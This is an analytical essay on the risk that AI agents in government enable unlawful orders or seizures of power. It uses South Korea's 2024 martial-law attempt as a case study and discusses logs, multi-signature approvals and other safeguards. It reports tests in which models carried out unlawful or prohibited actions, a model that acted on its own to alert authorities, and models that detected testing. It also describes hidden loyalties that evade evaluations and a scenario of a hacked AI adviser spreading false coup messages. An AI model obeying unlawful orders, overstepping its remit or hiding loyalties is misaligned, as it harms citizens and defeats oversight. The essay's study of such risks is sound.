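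Someone who breaks the law on a president's orders may go to prison. An article in Lawfare quotes the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who calls this threat to subordinates "a very powerful check" on executive officials. AI agents that replace human staff can't be threatened with prison. *Law-Following AI* calls agents with no legal limits on their loyalty "AI henchmen" and warns that they may follow unlawful orders much more readily than human employees would.

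According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a separate analysis, the proposal borrows from existing law on people who act for others. That law assumes that such agents must obey the law themselves, so an employer cannot profit by leaving the illegal part of a job to someone else.

Current models do not reliably refuse unlawful instructions. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a forum post about tests of AI agents, describes scenarios that would break European Union law. No developer's usage policy clearly allowed any of them, yet the models mostly carried out the prohibited actions. gentic.news, an AI news site, reports that 12 of 16 models in a McGill University study went along with unlawful orders in a simulated company. Another model, GPT-5.2, tried to message everyone in the building to call the emergency services. Most of the models recognised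 that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

In May 2025 Anthropic published tests of Claude Opus 4 in which the model had access to email and instructions to act boldly. In one test, it found apparent evidence that a drug company was falsifying trial results and tried to report this to the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic warned that such behaviour could go wrong if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

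That warning matters to governments because an AI agent may see only part of a case. A request for a politician's travel records looks like abuse unless the agent knows that a judge has approved it. Because misuse is rare, the same problem arises here as in automated flagging. A model that wrongly refused one lawful request in 1,000 would do so about 1,000 times in a million sessions, perhaps sometimes when lives were at stake. A foreign spy might also plant false evidence to make a military model refuse a lawful order.

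Officials can also manipulate a model into agreeing, for example by inventing a court order or breaking the task into harmless-looking parts. *The Dictatorship Eval*, a newsletter article on testing whether models will help would-be autocrats, points out that skilled users can usually get past a refusal, and asks whether we should expect government officials to behave like ordinary users or skilled ones. It adds that testing the public version of a model reveals nothing about changes its controllers make in private. A model with a hidden loyalty might refuse everyone except the person it serves, so good test results would not rule out such a loyalty.

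Someone also has to decide what is illegal. If government lawyers decide, they can tell the model that a disputed programme is lawful, just as government lawyers said the NSA's collection of call records was lawful. If the developer decides, a private company can veto government policy, which Thayer objected to in Anthropic's case. A legislature could write the rules, but Forethought lists basic questions that remain open, including which laws an AI should follow and how it should judge whether an action is likely to break them.

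Existing laws may not fit AI well. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. The analyst's search, for example, was wrong mainly because of his purpose, which he probably wouldn't type into the system.

A model that always obeys the law could also help a bad government. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. If a faction seized power and banned protests by decree, such a model might refuse to help the protesters. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call law-following AI only "plausibly desirable".

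A narrow rule seems more workable than a general duty to enforce the law. Forethought suggests that, at a minimum, AI in government should not help anyone undermine the constitutional order, though it accepts that this would be hard to assess. The US government already sets some standards for its models, which an executive order requires to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In less extreme cases, the model could complete the task and send a report to an inspector general, who can look up court orders that the model could not access. This would let some misuse through, but mistakenly refusing a task could stop a rescue, while a mistaken report would take up a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

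### Cost, privacy and spies

Storing the logs would be fairly cheap. If each session takes up 10 kilobytes of text, a million sessions take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone, though images and video would need far more. Reviewers' time and the delay while officials wait for approvals would be a bigger burden. Forethought takes the risk of slower adoption seriously because democracies also have to survive foreign competition, and it prefers safeguards that don't significantly reduce what governments can do with AI.

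The logs could endanger whistleblowers as well as the innocent people officials search for. An employee who asks the ministry's chatbot how to contact a watchdog reveals to anyone who can read the log that she may have something to report. Inspectors could reduce this risk by encrypting the requests so that two separate institutions have to agree before anyone can read them.

A central store of AI logs would be a target for foreign intelligence services because it could reveal everyone a government is investigating. In 2024 American officials said that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. Agencies can keep the logs on their own secure networks and send only digital fingerprints of them elsewhere, such as to a court, so a thief who broke into the court's systems would learn almost nothing. But the agencies would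 still need backups, and each backup is another copy that spies could steal.

### When a later government learns the rules

A dishonest government may exploit checks that an earlier, honest government designed. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that before officials can rely on AI at scale, they need standard tests that pass some actions and flag others. A later government inherits these tests, and its officials can test and reword an abusive policy until it passes. They might find a rule for choosing companies to inspect that satisfies every written standard but mostly catches the opposition's donors. Human reviewers could do the same work, but they interpret rules differently from one another, and some would object or talk to a reporter.

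The risk depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each version has a 1 per cent chance of passing review and surviving long enough to do damage, ten attempts give about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and two hundred attempts give about 87 per cent.

Peterson's model combines two ways in which a would-be autocrat who has taken office could succeed. One is open lawbreaking, which works with probability F₀. The other is abuse that stays within the rules. Its chance of success rises with the scale of AI use, x, and with how standardised the review is, s. The total probability of democratic failure is:

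F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs

Here μ₀ is the danger that exists without any standard system, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit one. More standardised review lowers F₀, because it makes open violations easier to detect, but it also raises μ. The table uses invented values (μ₀ = 0.05, ηx = 0.3 and F₀ = 0.4(1 − s)²) to show how the two effects can oppose each other.

| Standardisation, s | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | Either succeeds |
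|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 30% |

In this example, some standardisation helps a lot, but going from half to full standardisation makes things slightly worse. Peterson also finds that the danger can outlast its cause, because a government that expands AI quickly in a crisis may later reverse only part of the change. Rebuilding a system that many services depend on is expensive.

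Peterson's argument is theoretical, and he does not test it on real governments. He assumes that clearer rules leave plenty of disputed cases for an autocrat to exploit. He concedes that if the rules remove those cases quickly enough, the danger from standardisation could shrink or disappear.

Peterson's model still supports keeping logs. When he separates the two parts of the reform, records that help overseers see what happened always reduce the risk. The danger comes from predictable tests that insiders can practise on. Automated flagging could become such a test if the software immediately told an analyst that his search looked suspicious, because he could then reword it until the warning went away.

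Peterson recommends limiting how many versions officials can submit, separating the people who review a policy from those who carry it out, and giving courts or other bodies the means to reverse abuses quickly. Flagging software would therefore send its warnings to an outside reviewer, not to the user. The log should also keep failed attempts. An inspector who found 40 drafts of the same rule for choosing tax audits, each a little closer to passing, would have good reason to ask what the drafters were trying to achieve.

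## Would exposure come in time if someone seized control quickly?

An inspector might need months to compare the ministry analyst's searches with his case files. That is soon enough to discipline the analyst, but too late to stop a faction that takes command of a drone fleet overnight.

Hidden misuse can last for years because the people who could stop it don't know about it. Once they find out, they usually have time to call witnesses or go to court. In an open seizure everyone knows within minutes, and the difficulty is stopping the plotters before they can lock up the legislators and judges who would object. But plotters normally prepare in secret first, and exposure would help most at that stage.

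There is no known seizure of a state AI system, so the best evidence on timing comes from ordinary attempts to take power. South Korea's attempt in December 2024 is unusually well documented because people filmed much of it and courts have since questioned those involved.

### Six hours in Seoul

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, which gives the army powers that normally belong to civilian authorities. He accused the opposition, which held a majority in the National Assembly, of working with North Korean communists. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* calls this an attempted *self-coup*, in which a sitting leader uses illegal means to paralyse other state institutions.

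South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members vote to end it. Legislators and troops therefore raced each other to the chamber.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law on live television |
| About 22:50 | Police begin blocking the Assembly's gates; Lee Jae Myung, the opposition leader, livestreams his journey there and asks the public to come |
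| About 23:05 to 23:35 | Police let legislators in for half an hour, then shut the gates again; some climb the fence |
| About 23:25 | The martial law command bans political activity, including the Assembly's sessions, and claims control of the media |
| About 23:50 | The first special forces helicopters land in the grounds |
| About 00:35 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building, where staff have blocked corridors with furniture |
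| 01:02 | All 190 legislators present vote to end martial law |
| 04:30 | Yoon's cabinet lifts it |

Yoon announced what he was doing, so exposure was immediate. The vote came 2 hours and 35 minutes later, and he took almost three and a half more hours to comply.

Because of the publicity, legislators knew where to go and thousands of people came to the gates, where they got in the soldiers' way. Viewers around the world watched the troops on live streams, according to UNI Global Union's *UNI Apro welcomes Korean Constitutional Court decision to remove President*. Soldiers knew the country could see them, which probably made some of them more cautious.

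But a crowd and a camera could not have kept armed troops out for long, and several officers testified that they had held back. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who handled requests to fly over central Seoul, delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him what they were for. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun said his commander ordered him to bring legislators out of the building, but Cho told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Kwak Jong-geun, the head of the special forces, said Yoon phoned him at about 00:30 and told him to break down the doors and drag people out. Kwak didn't do so, and Yoon denies that he meant legislators.

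Others obeyed, including Cho Ji-ho, the national police chief, who sent hundreds of officers to the Assembly, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025). Newsday reports that the Constitutional Court found he had carried out Yoon's orders, clearly aware that they were unlawful.

When the same court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. The two causes are hard to separate. Prosecutors later accused the interior minister of telling the fire service to cut off power and water to news outlets critical of Yoon. No outlet lost power or water, so the publicity may also have depended partly on officials not following orders.

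### What the courts did afterwards

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024. The Constitutional Court questioned 16 witnesses over 11 hearings and took 111 days to decide, according to Korea Pro. All eight judges voted to remove him, according to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law.

In February 2026 a district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judge found that he had conspired with his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to subvert the constitutional order by sending troops to parliament, according to CNA's *Seoul court upholds ex-president Yoon's election conviction*. Yoon has appealed, arguing that declaring martial law is not in itself an insurrection and that he wanted to warn the opposition about abusing its power in the legislature. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and the appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027,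 according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

Yoon's separate seven-year sentence is already final. He received it for failing to consult the cabinet properly, falsifying and destroying the official proclamation, and using presidential guards to resist arrest (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

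Courts have punished his ministers too. Kim was sentenced to 30 years and Han Duck-soo, the prime minister, to 15, according to ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026). In October 2026 an appeals court cut the sentence of Park Sung-jae, the former justice minister, from 25 years to nine. The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years* (2026) reports that the court still convicted him of playing a key role in the insurrection, by having the official in charge of travel bans called in to work and asking how many people the prisons could hold. Both orders went through subordinates, who became witnesses. In an automated ministry, Park might have been able to check prison capacity and change the list of travel bans without involving subordinates.

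These sentences could make a future commander more willing to refuse. But no court could have finished a case in six hours, and the judges were free to hear these cases only because the attempt had failed.

### If the forces obeyed automatically

AI played no known part that night. Forethought thinks the commanders' refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe, and that AI systems loyal to one person could remove this check.

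Suppose autonomous machines had replaced the soldiers and helicopter crews, and obeyed any order from President Yoon. The airspace software would have cleared the flight because the order was valid, whatever its purpose. The machines could have reached the building 40 minutes earlier, before most of the legislators. Nobody would have told reinforcements to wait at the bridge, and Yoon would not have needed to phone a general who might later testify against him. He might not have gone on television either, since the machines would have acted without first being told, as soldiers and officials had to be, that martial law was in force.

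A plotter could seize power without automating a whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way, and that they often succeed by looking inevitable. In one of its scenarios, officers hack into an AI adviser that most of the military uses and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. This false message would persuade loyal officers that they were alone, whereas a cancelled election can help citizens see that others are angry too.

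The evidence supports only the first part of this argument. Testimony and court findings show that Korean officers held back and that this helped the Assembly vote. It is reasonable to infer that the vote might otherwise have failed, but this can't be tested. The rest is conjecture, which assumes that AI will become far more capable, that armies will come to rely on autonomous forces, that these forces could take over a building full of people without human soldiers, and that they would obey an unlawful order. Forethought itself expects some pressure on governments to make military systems follow the law.

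Machines could also be more dependable than people. Hundreds of Korean police officers obeyed unlawful orders, but threats and flattery would have no effect on a drone programmed never to enter the grounds of parliament. This protection depends on choosing the right rule. Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, but the soldiers in Seoul did not fire on anyone, so machines could have blocked the chamber's doors without breaking that rule. Geofencing, which stops a system from operating in certain places, would have been more useful, although someone with control of the software could change the restricted areas.

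### Signs before a seizure

Yoon planned martial law in secret for months. According to the indictment of Kim, his defence minister, Yoon met close associates about ten times from March 2024 to discuss it. In September he moved the previous defence minister, who had opposed the idea, to another post and gave the job to Kim, whom he had known since high school. Around that time, opposition politicians said publicly that Yoon was preparing to declare martial law. His office called this groundless, and Kim told a parliamentary hearing that such talk was out of date and asked whether the army would even follow the order.

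That October, South Korean drones flew over North Korea. An appeals court ruled on 4 December 2026 that Yoon had ordered the flights to create the conditions for martial law, and sentenced him to 23 years in prison, according to Reuters' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case*. Yoon says the flights were a legitimate response to provocations such as the rubbish-filled balloons North Korea had been sending across the border.

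The opposition was right, but in September 2024 it could not prove it. Presidents often appoint their friends, and the balloons were real.

A seizure that relied on government AI might produce some further signs.

| Possible sign | Who could see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A few officials get exclusive access to a powerful model | The supplier; an inspector general who can read the list of accounts | The model is good at hacking, so wider access would be dangerous |
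| Command permissions move to one person | System administrators; military inspectors | A reorganisation, or the death of a commander |
| Reviewers lose their posts or their access | The reviewers, legislators and the press | Retirement, budget cuts or a new government's choice of staff |
| Logging stops | A court or other body that expects regular fingerprints of the log | A power failure or a change of software |
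| Computing use rises without explanation | The cloud company; auditors who see the bills | Training a new model, or a lawful secret project |

The people who can see one of these signs may have no way of learning about the others. A cloud company might notice the extra computing, and a legislator might hear that a reviewer on a classified programme was dismissed, without either knowing what the other has found. They need a single body they can all report to, such as a security-cleared committee with its own technical staff.

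Several signs together are much stronger evidence than one, but only if they have separate causes. If three signs each appeared independently in one ordinary month out of ten, all three would appear together in one month out of 1,000. But a war could cause them all at once. The army might give a few officers a new model, simplify its command structure, transfer its reviewers and buy more computing power, all for good reasons. Forethought expects governments to rush AI into service in such a crisis, which is when the danger would be greatest and the signs would be hardest to interpret.

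A gap in the log is probably the most useful sign, because an inspector can quickly check whether a power failure caused it. A power failure would have stopped other systems at the same moment, and the log should resume once the power is back. Officials with something to hide do think about such records. The charges behind Yoon's seven-year sentence included directing an army commander to delete records from secure military phones, according to The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence*.

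### Early access to new models

An American executive order shows how officials can get early access to a powerful model for a legitimate purpose. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and the text appeared in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It told several departments to set up a voluntary arrangement with AI developers within 60 days, which would work as follows:

1. Officials assess how good a model is at hacking, using a classified test.
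2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether it is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government helps the developer choose those partners, who use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

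The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

The arrangement's stated purpose is defence. A model that can find software flaws can help the government fix its systems before attackers get something similar. Forethought itself recommends giving powerful hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems. The government's access is also far from exclusive, because the developer's staff can use the model throughout.

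Forethought adds, however, that several parties should closely monitor this work, since someone looking for flaws to repair could secretly keep a few to exploit. The order calls for protections against leaks and dishonest insiders, and leaves the departments and developers to settle the conditions on use. It gives no role to Congress, the courts or inspectors general, and does not direct agencies to record what they do with a model during the 30 days. The NSA's inspector general could still investigate under existing law. A log of every session, open to that inspector general and the intelligence committees, would make an investigation much easier.

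### Measures that would buy time

Forethought proposes several ways to slow a seizure of power or make it require more people. No government appears to have responded publicly to these proposals. The closest official objection came in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, when Emil Michael complained about having to call a company for permission during an operation.

Under one proposal, large groups of autonomous weapons would act only on orders that several people had approved. Bigger changes to the weapons' objectives would need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order. The software could hold each order until enough officials had signed it with their own digital keys.

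Suppose each of five approvers has a 30 per cent chance of going along with a plot and a 90 per cent chance of being available to approve a lawful order in time.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a plot gets them | Chance that a lawful order gets them in time |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 30% | 90% |
| Any three of five | 16% | 99% |
| Any four of five | 3% | 92% |
| All five | 0.2% | 59% |

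Requiring any four of the five to sign is safer than relying on one person, and slightly more dependable because a single absence doesn't block the order. But the calculation assumes that the five decide independently. If the president has chosen them all for their loyalty, the extra signatures add very little protection.

South Korea already had a weak rule of this kind. The cabinet had to deliberate before Yoon declared martial law, although it could not veto the declaration. He called 11 of its members to his office shortly before going on television, and several later testified that he had simply told them his decision. Nine others heard from him too late or not at all, the Los Angeles Times reports. Software that requires signatures before acting would be harder to ignore than a cabinet, as long as no administrator loyal to the president could remove that requirement.

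Approval takes minutes, or longer if an official is asleep. The military may still be able to act quickly enough, since two officers already have to act together to launch an American land-based nuclear missile, though the president alone can give the order. Defence against incoming missiles can't wait that long, so it would need approval in advance, and plotters would try to make their operation fit that exception. Approvers may also sign without thinking, and adding more of them won't help if none has time to read the order. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control when AI shortens the time available to intervene.

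Buying from several suppliers would protect against a hidden loyalty in one company's systems. Forethought recommends using different AI developers as well as different manufacturers, because five drone makers that all used the same model could all inherit its flaws. This would barely slow the army in battle but could add months to procurement, since the army has to test each system and make them all work together. It might also have to buy some systems that are not the best available. The Pentagon seems to have no objection in principle, as it has deals with eight companies for its classified networks. But using many suppliers would not protect against a president whose orders all their systems obey.

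Limiting how much force one person can command addresses that danger more directly. In one version, each junior officer would control a small group of machines, so a general who wanted a large force would have to go through human subordinates. That would keep officers in positions like Colonel Cho's, where they can tell the reinforcements to wait. The delay could matter in an attack that needs hundreds of drones to move at once. An army could also reasonably object that divided control causes confusion and that an enemy without such limits would react faster. The limits would also need to be written into law. Forethought notes that only a Defense Department directive governs American autonomous weapons, and that the department could withdraw it at any time.

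Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch that people control and does not depend on the AI's judgement. It would stop the machines quickly if somebody used them against the government. But an enemy who stole the codes could disarm the country, and a plotter who held them could shut down the loyal units and keep his own running. The switch would therefore need several keyholders too.

The last measure is automatic notice to an outside body, such as a court or a legislative committee, whenever command permissions change. The notice should go out before the change takes effect. The covert-action law allows 48 hours to write up an emergency decision, but martial law in South Korea lasted only about six hours. The army could wait 24 hours for a routine reorganisation, but not to replace a commander killed in battle, so it would need to make some changes immediately and report them at the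 same time. Anyone who used that exception in peacetime would attract attention.

The US government would probably object that Congress cannot make the commander-in-chief wait, since it made a similar argument about the 30 days' notice required for dismissing inspectors general. It could add that a list of who commands which weapons would be valuable to a foreign spy. Sending the notice to only a few cleared people would reduce that risk, but plotters would then have fewer people to detain. In Seoul, 190 legislators reached the chamber, 39 more than they needed.
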